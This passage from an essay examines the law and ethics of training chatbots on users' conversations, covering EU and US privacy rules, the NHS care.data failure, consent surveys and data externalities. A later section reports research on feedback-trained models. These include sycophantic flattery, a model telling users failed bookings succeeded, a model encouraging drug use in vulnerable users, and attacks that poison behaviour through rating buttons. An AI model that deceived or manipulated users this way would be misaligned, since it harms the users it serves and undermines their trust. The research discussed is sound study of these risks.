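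In February 2026, the EDPB and its sister body for EU institutions supported the proposal's legitimate-interest article on condition that it came with safeguards. The Council, which represents member governments, rejected the article in a draft of 15 April. Agence Europe described this as final in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that a draft of 21 May restored the article.

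EU governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It includes the article, renumbered 88bis, but it isn't law, so the existing GDPR applies for now. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the governments then have to negotiate. In early October the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). On 19 November a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers to protect people's rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

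Opinions differ on how much the Council's text would change the law. The privacy group noyb calls the text "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including the use of chats typed decades ago. Under Cornelißen's narrower reading, people could still object, and companies would still have to weigh people's interests because the balancing test is part of the legal basis the article refers to.

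Cornelißen's reading seems closer to how the article works, but noyb is right that the safeguards are thin. noyb points out that the right to object would apply anyway. A balancing test also has less effect in practice if regulators are applying a law that already treats AI training as a proper use of legitimate interest.

The sources also disagree about Germany. noyb writes that the text passed with German support, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both may be partly right, because Germany's main complaints concerned other parts of the package, such as trade secrets and cookies.

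The Council's exception for sensitive data would matter most for Marta. Companies could not deliberately collect such data for training, but they could keep training if some remained by accident. They would have to delete any they found or, if that wasn't technically possible, stop it from appearing in the model's answers or reaching others.

The exception would remove the risk that one missed hospital letter makes a whole dataset unlawful. It less clearly fits a chatbot that invites people to ask about their health, because a company that knows it receives millions of medical questions a week can't easily describe them as accidental.

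### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and King and colleagues report that the latest attempt to pass one died in committee in 2024. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not consumer chatbots. If Marta lived in the United States, the hospital would have to protect her letter, but that duty wouldn't apply to the letter once it was in a chatbot.

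California's privacy law is the strongest of the 20 state laws that King and colleagues count. It lets people see, correct and delete their data, stop its sale or sharing, and limit the use of sensitive information. None of these rights requires a company to ask before it trains. Opting out of a sale doesn't stop the company that collected the chats from training its own model on them. The right to limit might do more, but a developer would surely try to use the law's exception for improving a company's own service.

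Many other states require consent for sensitive data such as a medical diagnosis. Virginia defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR, but its law doesn't restrict internal research to develop or improve products. Marta would have her best American case under Washington State's health data law, which is stricter. It requires consent to collect health data beyond what a service needs, doesn't count accepting general terms as consent, and lets people sue.

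The newer rules mostly require disclosure. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. King and colleagues expected little from it because the summaries can be very general and the law is hard to enforce. In July 2026, Connecticut began requiring companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. Both laws could help researchers compare companies, but they won't give many users a real choice because few people read such notices.

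The federal children's privacy rule is closer to an opt-in. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 require covered services to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to another company for AI training. The rule applies only to children under 13, so teenagers don't have this protection.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected. The commission had already brought a similar case in 2004 over a changed privacy policy.

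Anthropic's 2025 change would probably pass this test, because the company asked existing users and left old chats out unless people resumed them. The warning is much less useful against a company that has trained by default since launch, because it hasn't broken an earlier promise. When King and colleagues wrote in 2025, the commission hadn't taken privacy action against any large chatbot developer.

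### Should the law require an opt-in?

Two proposals in the US Congress would go further. In 2024 Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced a bill requiring online platforms to get express, informed consent before training AI on personal data. It died without a vote. In 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that train on their personal data or copyrighted works without prior consent.

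An opt-in rule is easier for outsiders to check, because a regulator can see in the app whether the training setting is off by default. Under legitimate interest, the company weighs its own interests against its users', and the regulator may not see that analysis until years after training. A legal rule would also help companies that want to ask for opt-in consent but worry about competitors that don't; Anthropic used to have an opt-in and dropped it.

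The best argument against requiring users to opt in is that it would put small developers at a disadvantage. If 5% of users opted in, ChatGPT would still have tens of millions of contributors, while a start-up with 20,000 users would have 1,000, possibly too few to improve a product for a specialised job.

Some evidence suggests that privacy rules can favour large firms. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors just after the GDPR took effect, and that the market for those vendors became about 17% more concentrated. That was a short-term effect in a different market, but it's a good reason to take the worry seriously.

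noyb argues that permissive rules favour the large companies, because they already hold decades of data and have the money to train on it. This is convincing for old archives. It's less convincing for new chats, where a start-up may have little besides its own users' logs. A lawmaker could deal with both concerns by requiring an opt-in for everyone and applying it to stored chats as well as new ones. Small developers would still collect less, but their largest competitors couldn't use archives that nobody had agreed to contribute.

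Public funding for donated datasets would be a better way to help small companies than exempting them. An exemption would be simpler, and the Council has suggested that the Commission study whether the GDPR's burdens on small companies are proportionate. But Marta's letter is just as sensitive in a start-up's database, which may also be less secure.

In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia's government argued that an exception for AI would undermine a law meant to apply equally to all technologies. Latvia was criticising a rule that would make AI training easier, but the same objection applies to an opt-in rule written only for AI. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring consent whenever a company reuses private messages or uploaded files for something other than the service the person asked for.

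Such a rule would cover a chatbot, an email provider and a relationship app like Scatter Lab's. It could still let a company count how often programmers keep a suggested edit, since that doesn't require reading what anyone wrote. The balancing test should still apply when people agree, because Marta's agreement doesn't by itself make it fair to train on what her letter reveals about her son.

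## What makes a lawful programme legitimate

A training programme is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it. These people include contributors such as Marta, people such as her son, who appear in someone else's logs, and everyone who later uses the model. They can have good reason to accept the programme even if they dislike it, just as many people dislike paying tax but have good reason to accept a tax system that treats them fairly.

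A lawful programme can fail this test. Even if a regulator accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for training on Marta's chats, she could fairly complain that the company had explained the training only on a page she had no reason to open. Popularity doesn't prove a programme legitimate either, since people may be relaxed about it because they know little about it. Few people in the UK survey by Malki's team worried about training, but most hadn't heard that staff might read chats. Trust in a company is also different from legitimacy, because a pleasant product can win trust whether or not anyone looks after the logs.

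### Social licence

Health researchers often discuss this problem in terms of "social licence", the public acceptance an organisation needs on top of legal permission. The sociologist Everett Hughes used the term in the 1950s for the approval communities give to certain professions, according to *The social licence for data-intensive health research*. Writers on business later applied it to mining. A mining company with all its permits can still face costly delays and stricter rules if the public turns against it.

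*The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) uses the idea of a social licence to explain why care.data, the English health service's attempt to build a national database of GP records, failed. It concludes that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy".

A social licence isn't quite the same as legitimacy, which depends on whether people would have good reason to go along with a practice if they knew about it. If a social licence only means that people go along with the practice, a company could keep its licence by making sure nobody noticed. Carter and colleagues come close to the standard for legitimacy when they say that reasonable citizens must be able to see both the decision and the process behind it as defensible.

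### The failure of care.data

NHS England planned to copy data from GP records into a national database every month and combine it with hospital records. A public body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, would hold the data. The programme's six official aims ranged from better care to economic growth through health research. GPs' contracts required them to hand over the data unless a patient objected.

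Patients could make two kinds of objection, both by telling their GP. One kept their GP record from leaving the practice, and the other stopped the centre from passing on identifiable information about them from any source. The National Data Guardian's *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016) reports that in September 2013 the health secretary promised that people who spoke to their GP would have their wishes respected.

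In January 2014 NHS England sent a leaflet about the plan to 26.5 million households. Carter and colleagues point out that it wasn't addressed by name and could have been mistaken for junk mail. It described the benefits but not the risks, and had no opt-out form. The BBC's *Adults 'unaware of NHS data plans'* reported a poll of 860 adults in which 29% remembered getting the leaflet and about 45% didn't know about the plan. NHS England's chief data officer was pleased that more than half did know.

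NHS England paused the programme on 18 February 2014, before it had collected any GP data, after criticism from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the British Medical Association and others. Around the same time, the Telegraph reported that the centre's predecessor had sold hospital data on 47 million patients to a society of actuaries. According to National Health Executive, the centre replied that the data didn't include full postcodes or dates of birth and that nobody had used it to set individual premiums. It also admitted that its predecessor should have examined the request more carefully.

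The centre then asked one of its directors, Nick Partridge, to review its predecessor's data releases. Partridge (2014), in *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre*, counted 3,059 releases of potentially identifiable data over eight years, 588 of them to private companies. In two cases, nobody could say for certain who had received the data. Nine research studies were getting death records without the required approval. Partridge found no deliberate wrongdoing. No patient had ever complained, but patients didn't know about the releases and so had little chance to complain.

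The UK data regulator, the ICO, also found that the centre had offered patients an opt-out from data sharing and then not implemented it (*Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC)*, 2016). Think Digital Partners (2017) puts the number of affected opt-outs at about 700,000, going back to early 2014.

In July 2016 the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient data, proposed a simpler opt-out that went further than the one planned for care.data. NHS England closed care.data in response, according to the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*.

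Carter and colleagues, writing while the programme was paused, gave three reasons for the trouble. People had too few signs that care.data was trustworthy, it changed what they expected from their GP, and they weren't sure that it served the public. All three are plausible, though a single case can't show which mattered most. The ignored opt-outs, which the regulator dealt with only later, complicate this explanation. The plan may have been lawful, but the body chosen to run it was breaking a promise about data it already held.

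### What the later opt-out showed

Since 2018, patients in England have had a single national opt-out from most uses of their data for research and planning. About 2.2% had registered the equivalent objection by 2016, according to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026). medConfidential is a campaign group that defends opt-outs, but these are official figures. Tazare and colleagues found that the government's attempt to launch a successor to care.data in 2021 nearly doubled the number of opt-outs in a month. In May 2026 the rate was still 5.62%.

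Many more people think they have opted out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) reports that 27% of 1,279 UK adults surveyed said they had done so. The survey covered the whole UK and the register covers only England, but that can't explain most of the difference. GP practices hold a separate opt-out that covers about 3% of patients. Even if nobody had registered both, the two together would cover only about 9%, so most of the 27% are probably mistaken.

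A programme is less legitimate if it uses data from people who wrongly believe they have refused than if those people simply don't know their data is being used. A chatbot user could easily make this mistake after deleting a chat, or after switching off training in one product but not another. A company could prevent many of these mistakes by occasionally showing users their current setting.

Understanding Patient Data also found that opting out doesn't simply mean opposition. Among people who said they had opted out, 64% were confident that the NHS protects their data well, compared with 52% of everyone surveyed. But most people who said they had opted out probably hadn't, and some may have felt confident because they thought they had.

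The public's view of the default seems to depend on how people are asked. A 2014 poll of 1,958 UK adults, reported by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, found that more than half didn't want care.data to be opt-out. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) describes the views of 106 people who finished 18 hours of workshops on health data. Most preferred opt-out to opt-in. About a quarter saw a strong case for allowing no opt-out, because they thought people who receive free care should let the health service learn from their records.

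The workshops gave people far more information than a poll can, so their conclusion deserves more weight. But NHS England helped run them, and medConfidential calls parts of the government's public engagement on these opt-outs "little more than push polls". The support was also conditional. Participants wanted a simpler system that people knew about, and thought low awareness undermined the legitimacy of the existing one. They also wanted to keep the right to refuse research uses, partly because private companies might profit.

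### How far chat logs are like health records

Training a chatbot on users' conversations by default raises several of the problems that care.data had. People reveal private things to get help, and an organisation reuses them for another purpose. It takes silence as permission, although many people never saw the notice.

The case for an opt-out is weaker for a chatbot company than for the NHS, though. The workshop participants accepted opt-out largely because they saw the NHS as a shared public service. Marta may get a chatbot for free, but she doesn't own a share of it as a citizen, and a subscriber who pays $20 a month has already given something in return. People worried that care.data might let companies get data from a public body, whereas a chatbot company already collects the data itself.

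On the other hand, Marta can change chatbots much more easily than a patient can find another national health service, which gives companies some reason to behave well. But most of the big chatbots train on chats by default, so switching may not keep hers out of training, and it doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Refusing can also have more drawbacks than it did under care.data. Patients who objected to that programme kept the same medical care, while Gemini users who turn off Keep Activity lose some features.

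Patients also had well-organised allies in doctors' professional bodies, which understood the plan, objected publicly and helped to stop it within weeks. Chatbot users have no profession to defend their interests against the company, which is one reason to consider bodies that could represent them.

### What ChatGPT users found appropriate

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, which surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, provides the most direct evidence on what people think makes sharing chats acceptable. Of these users, 82% considered chats "sensitive" or "highly sensitive", which put chats above emails and below phone calls. Each person then read 30 short scenarios about someone sharing their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate and how concerning each was.

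The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, why, and whether the user had been asked for consent. The baseline was a hospital in the United States that used anonymised chats to improve people's experience of AI and requested consent in advance. It scored about 41 for appropriateness and 62 for concern. The table shows how much some changes moved those scores.

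| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told about the collection | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told but not asked | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
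| Training future AI models instead of improving user experience | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |

No change of recipient or purpose had a significant effect, even when the recipient was an insurer or the purpose was advertising. Consent and the privacy safeguards did have effects, but small ones. Removing all of them would lower the appropriateness score by less than 8 points, and even with all of them in place the score was below the neutral 50. (The evidence on anonymising is also weaker than the paper reports. The effect is about 2.3 times its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. If anonymising made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect that large about 2% of the time, whereas the paper puts the figure below 0.1%.)

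The survey doesn't show that people are indifferent to who gets their chats. Thirty similar paragraphs are tedious, and participants may have stopped noticing the details. In a pilot, the researchers made participants spend at least five seconds on each scenario. This noticeably lengthened the survey, which suggests that many had been spending less. The researchers dropped the rule because participants disliked it. When Understanding Patient Data asked directly about partners for the NHS, about half of people supported universities and research organisations, but only 35% supported technology companies.

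The result for consent is also hard to interpret. The scenarios said the user "was asked" but never said the user agreed. Some participants may have imagined saying no and seeing their chats shared anyway, which could explain why asking users scored no better than telling them.

Judging an imagined case of sharing is also different from choosing to share. Despite their doubts about ChatGPT's privacy, 47% of the participants had discussed health with it. They were also fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history in return for more personal answers, with an average score of 63, compared with 17 for their email. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) had language models predict answers from this survey and four others, and found that people's general attitudes to privacy were often not the best predictor of what they would share in a particular situation. Neither a company nor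 its critics can therefore prove their case about a programme's legitimacy by quoting a survey.

### Who gains from the logs

Developers often argue that shared chats make AI better for everyone. OpenAI puts this claim in the name of its training setting, and Anthropic says that chats help its safety systems raise fewer false alarms. The argument has some merit, because if Marta's log helps prevent false alarms, it could benefit millions of people who never shared anything, many of them on free accounts.

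One objection is that the company keeps most of the logs' value. It owns the improved model, sets the price, and usually keeps the logs from rivals and outside researchers. It also decides what counts as an improvement. When Meta trained a model on heart reactions, for example, the model received more hearts but became less helpful.

Both sides are partly right, because many people benefit from using a better model, but the company keeps the control and profit. A developer could strengthen its claim that training on users' chats benefits everyone by publishing how often its safety system wrongly blocks medical questions with and without that training. Without such figures, users mostly have to take the claim on trust.

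A programme can make a profit and still be legitimate. Carter and colleagues say that research can serve economic aims if people can hold those in charge to account. They also ask for reciprocity, so that people get something back for what they give, and for protection against exploitation.

Paying each contributor would probably do little for reciprocity. If a company divided $100 million a year (an invented figure) among 700 million users, each would get about 14 cents. The company could give back more by giving everyone something useful, such as a free safety classifier that hospitals and small developers could run themselves. It could also publish what it learned about where its chatbot gives bad medical advice, without publishing anyone's logs.

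Contributors also need limits on what the company can do later. NHS England gathered GP data during the pandemic for Covid research, and researchers later used it to train an AI model called Foresight. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the project uses de-identified data from about 57 million people to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, and lists it as paused. The RCGP (2025) objected that GPs had supplied the data for Covid research and hadn't agreed to AI training. The doctors responsible for the records clearly hadn't expected this use, though the researchers could argue that predicting health after Covid is Covid research. A chatbot company could avoid a similar dispute by naming uses it will never allow, such as selling chats to insurers, and by asking contributors again before adding a new kind of use.

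Someone outside the company then has to check that it keeps to those limits. Partridge's review found the missing records and unapproved studies only because the centre's board ordered an investigation and had outside accountants do the checking. Partridge recommended regular audits, one clear process for every release, and a public register of who received data and why. A chatbot company could publish a similar register listing the models it had trained on users' chats, the months the chats came from, the contractors who had read them, and the number of people who had refused. An independent auditor could test whether a sample of opt-outs worked, which would have caught the NHS's failure much sooner.

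These measures would give people better reasons to accept training, but people would still need the right to refuse. Strong security reassured most people in the NHS workshops and made some of them less insistent on an opt-out. But many of the transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse whom NHS England consulted separately still feared that someone could use de-identified data against them, or for a purpose they objected to. A company can reduce the first risk with better safeguards, but a person who objects to the purpose needs a way to refuse.

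## Can individual consent cover effects on everyone?

Suppose a company asked Marta properly. It explained training in plain sentences, left the toggle unset, and told her that staff might read her hospital letter. She understood and said yes. Her son, whose name is in the letter, still hasn't agreed to anything, and neither have the millions of strangers who will use the next model. They are the starting point for an argument that consent can't justify training on logs, however well the company asks:

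1. A person can consent only to what is hers to permit.
2. Training on her logs affects people who haven't consented.
3. Some of these effects are serious enough that those people could fairly complain.
4. So contributors' consent can't, by itself, justify the whole practice.

People can generally permit only what is theirs to permit. Marta can lend her own car but not her neighbour's. Parents can consent for small children, and a parliament can bind people who voted against it, but both rely on a kind of authority that Marta doesn't have over her adult son, let alone strangers.

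Under this conclusion, training on logs could still be justified, but the company would need a reason besides the contributors' agreement. How good that reason has to be depends on how training affects other people. Training can expose information about them and change how the chatbot behaves towards them.

### Information about people who never agreed

Some of the people exposed are named in the logs, like Marta's consultant and her son. Others appear because a user is angry with them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In some of them, the chatbot labelled a person the user was describing "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive". The paper doesn't report how common this was. Someone described this way may not have an account or know that the conversation exists, in which case they can't correct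 it or ask the company to delete it.

Removing names helps these people, but a company can also learn about someone who doesn't appear in any log by studying people who resemble her. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, published in Communications of the ACM, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe how the retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy. Its analysts identified what was distinctive about the purchases of the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then searched everyone else's purchases for the same pattern, so Target could infer that a woman was pregnant even if she had carefully avoided the registry.

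Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "the tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people's willingness to share determines what a company can infer about everyone else. They add that refusing protects a person less as the people who agree become more representative of everyone. A chatbot company that gets a wider range of people to contribute therefore improves its data but also weakens the protection that others get from refusing.

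*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) distinguishes two relationships that data creates. The "vertical" one is between a person and the company that collects her data. The "horizontal" one is between that person and everyone the company can treat differently because they have something in common with her. Privacy law mostly deals with the vertical relationship.

In one of Viljoen's examples, Adam regrets having been in a gang. He posts photos of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and tags them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company trains recognition software on the photos, and Ben faces serious consequences because he has the same tattoo. Nothing was wrong with Adam's consent, since he shared the photos willingly and approves of how the company used them. Giving him stronger rights over his data therefore wouldn't help Ben. LPE Project's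 *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* makes the same point about a person who lets Google collect her data "even under gold standard consent", since Google can still use it to profile people like her.

Economists call an effect like the one on Ben a data externality, meaning an effect of one person's data sharing on people who didn't agree to it. Viljoen accepts the description but finds it too weak, because a factory owner would get rid of the pollution if that cost nothing, whereas a data company collects Adam's photos to learn about people like Ben.

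This is partly true of chatbots. Marta's log is useful only if the model can apply what it learns to strangers. But the company mainly wants the model to learn about ibuprofen and kidneys, and has less reason to work out which strangers have kidney disease. A model that could recognise early signs of kidney disease in someone's questions might prompt that person to see a doctor, or it might help an insurer turn them down. They would have a fair complaint about the second use, so how serious the externality is depends heavily on what the company does with the model.

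### How much one disclosure can reveal

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the economics of these externalities. Its opening example has two people, each with a trait that a company wants to estimate, such as a health risk. The traits follow bell curves and have correlation ρ. "Leaked information" is the amount by which new data reduces the company's average squared error.

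Before anyone shares, the company's best guess about the second person is the population average, and its average squared error is the trait's variance, σ². If the first person reveals her trait, the company can improve its guess about the second, and the error falls to (1 − ρ²)σ². So

leaked information about the second person = σ² − (1 − ρ²)σ² = ρ²σ²

If two people's traits have a correlation of 0.8, which is very strong, one person's disclosure removes 64% of the variance in the other's trait, even though the second person has shared nothing. At 0.3, which is more realistic for many traits, the disclosure removes only 9%. The leak is also smaller in the paper's main model, which adds random error to what people share. If that error varies as much as the trait does, a disclosure removes 32% of the variance at a correlation of 0.8.

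This version of the example without noise uses invented prices. The company would pay up to $10 for complete information about either person. The first person doesn't much mind sharing her information and sells it for $5. The second cares a lot about her privacy and wouldn't sell for less than $30.

| Effect of the first person's sale | Value |
|---|---|
| Company gains information about the first person | +$10.00 |
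| Company gains 64% of the information about the second | +$6.40 |
| First person loses privacy | −$5.00 |
| Second person loses 64% of her privacy | −$19.20 |
| Total | −$7.80 |

The $5 payment doesn't appear in the table because it only moves money from the company to the first person. The company comes out well ahead, the first person is no worse off, and her consent was valid. But the sale does more harm than good because of the harm to the second person, who bears most of it.

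The second person also has less privacy left to protect. She would have wanted $30 before the sale, but would now accept $10.80 for the remaining 36% of her privacy. That price falls towards zero as the correlation approaches 1. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that data is underpriced and that people share too much of it. They also find that competition between platforms doesn't fix this and can make it worse.

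Their result is another reason not to conclude from low opt-out rates that users don't care about privacy. A user might care about her privacy and still leave training on because she thinks the company already has plenty of chats from people like her. But most people in the UK survey by Malki's team didn't know they could opt out, and that probably explains more of the low rates.

Sharing can also be worthwhile in the same model. If the second person valued her privacy at only $8, she would lose $5.12 and the sale would produce a total gain of $6.28. In general, the best outcome in the model involves quite a lot of sharing, except by people whose data reveals too much about others who mind. The model assumes that people lose when a company knows more about them, but Marta might well gain if the chatbot had learned from other kidney patients to ask about her kidneys before recommending ibuprofen.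 The 64% therefore measures how much the company has learned about someone, which may or may not hurt her.

### Everyone gets the model that contributors shaped

The effect on behaviour doesn't require the company to learn anything about the person affected. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users contribute ratings, and 70% of them reward flattery. Among the other 95%, only 40% would. (These numbers are invented.) The share of all users who would reward flattery is

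0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 40% = 41.5%

Most users would rather not be flattered, but the ratings favour flattery by 70 to 30. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score flattery highly, and more ratings from the same 5% of users would only increase its statistical confidence.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. When Meta trained a model on heart reactions, Han and colleagues had it write four replies to each prompt and learn from the highest-scoring one. Suppose the old model flatters in half of its replies, and only flattery separates a high score from a low one. At least one of the four replies will flatter about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), so training will mostly reinforce flattery. If the reward model had learned from everyone, the chosen reply would flatter only when all four did, about 6% of the time. Neither figure is close to 41.5%, because the method always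 picks the majority's favourite. So even if every user contributed, a large minority would get a chatbot they didn't want.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general account of sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user's false belief. It proves that training increases sycophancy when agreement goes together with high scores among the replies the old model would give. If training is gentle, this means that agreeing replies score better on average than correcting ones, but if training is more aggressive, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can be enough. A model that almost never agrees with errors before this training has little sycophancy to amplify. In the paper's experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and the models' behaviour shifted accordingly.

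Real users seem to be split. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. With a split this close, the outcome could easily depend on who leaves ratings.

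### What happened when companies trained on ratings

OpenAI accidentally provided the best-known example. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

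Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Opting out of training presumably protected nobody, since that setting controls whose chats are used for training and has no effect on which model a person gets.

This evidence about ratings is only suggestive, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The Meta experiment is stronger evidence because its models differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Han and colleagues also warn that a model trained too hard on hearts starts adding lines that attract them, such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People mostly left hearts in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, but someone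 who never left one could still get the bubblier model.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage habits such as drug use in users who would reward this. It did so even when those users were only 2% of the total, and it behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety training had little effect. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes taught the model subtler forms of manipulation.

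Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that some would reward bad behaviour, and they describe one of their four scenarios as unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pick out vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in real products. If it did happen, a vulnerable person who had never rated anything could get the harmful replies because she wrote like people who had, which would put her in the same position as Ben with his tattoo.

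Ratings from real users give a more mixed picture. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or with its data, classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude to find those that might leave a user with false beliefs or with choices that weren't really their own. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user already seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted on what Claude said and regretted it. Users seem to rate conversations poorly when they notice the harm, but favorably in some cases when they don't.

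But the team then tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts written to tempt a chatbot into such replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies didn't much change how often the bad ones appeared. A company can therefore train on human preferences without copying every bias in its raw ratings, although this reward model didn't reliably discourage the bad replies either.

People can also use ratings to cause harm deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a person with only ordinary access to a chatbot's feedback buttons can lastingly change how the model behaves for everyone.

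### Are these effects serious?

A chatbot's flattery can affect people outside the conversation. It can make a user less willing to apologize to someone, who may never have used a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with participants who got a non-sycophantic chatbot, those who got a sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also thought its replies were better.

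The study measured what people said they would do straight after the chat, so we don't know how many apologies the chats actually prevented. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that one sycophantic conversation made participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Both results could be right, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise. But the newer result makes the effect on people outside the conversation less certain.

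In another of their experiments, people talked to an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. Some people value what critics call sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt that ChatGPT's validation had improved their mental health, and others who could no longer tell which of its praise to believe.

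The average harm from a somewhat flattering chatbot therefore looks small. The third premise has stronger support in rare, severe cases, such as a chatbot that encourages someone's addiction, and in the exposure of people like Marta's son.

A company could fit its chatbot to each user to avoid imposing one group's taste on everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this. Someone who wanted blunt answers could get them even if most contributors preferred flattery. But the paper also warns that a model that has learned a person's weaknesses could use them to persuade her, or gradually change what she wants. Personalisation would mostly settle disagreements about tone, and wouldn't protect the people in the experiment by Williams's team, who were harmed because the model adapted to them so well.

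### Most choices affect other people

When a local café closes because too many customers stopped going, the remaining regulars lose something they cared about. Few people would say the customers who left needed the regulars' consent. Shoppers' choices also affect what shops stock for everyone else. Chatbot users might seem to be doing nothing worse when their ratings change how the chatbot responds to other people.

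I think this objection succeeds against part of the argument. An effect on someone counts only if she has a claim against it. A user has no claim to a chatbot with a dry sense of humour, just as the regulars have no claim to a café. But she can fairly demand that the chatbot not lie to her about a booking, and Marta's son can fairly object to a company using details of his family life. The argument should therefore be limited to effects such as exposure, deception and manipulation, and exclude matters of taste.

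### One log changes almost nothing

A model trained without Marta's log would probably be indistinguishable from one trained with it. Viljoen grants that one person's data is typically "essentially meaningless" by itself, and that a company loses very little when one person refuses. So it seems strange to say that Marta needed anyone's permission.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar puzzle in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer still acted wrongly, because each knowingly took part in a set of acts that together caused great harm.

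Unlike the torturers, Marta has no reason to expect a terrible result, and the model may well help people. But the example shows why tiny individual effects don't settle whether the programme is acceptable. The company collects the logs, combines them and sees the result, so it has to justify their combined effect.

Some individual logs do matter. Marta's letter could expose her son whether or not anyone else contributes. Small groups of ratings can also have large effects, as Peng's team found with the users who marked down proper refusals.

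### The developer decides how the model behaves

Users give feedback by clicking buttons, and the company decides how to use it in training. Han and colleagues set the weight on heart reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. After its 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

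This is right, so contributors usually aren't to blame for how a model treats strangers. But it doesn't show that their consent justifies the practice. If the developer is responsible for the chatbot's behaviour, it can't defend that behaviour by pointing out that people agreed to supply the ratings.

As the objection shows, this part of the argument isn't really about logs. A company could hire 40 annotators who love flattery, train on their ratings, and give everyone a flattering chatbot without using any user's conversations. Marta would have the same complaint. Any developer owes its users some justification for how a model behaves, wherever the training data came from. But training on users' ratings adds particular risks, because users decide for themselves whether to rate a reply, and they judge it while they are still upset, hopeful or in a hurry.

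### Nobody should have a veto

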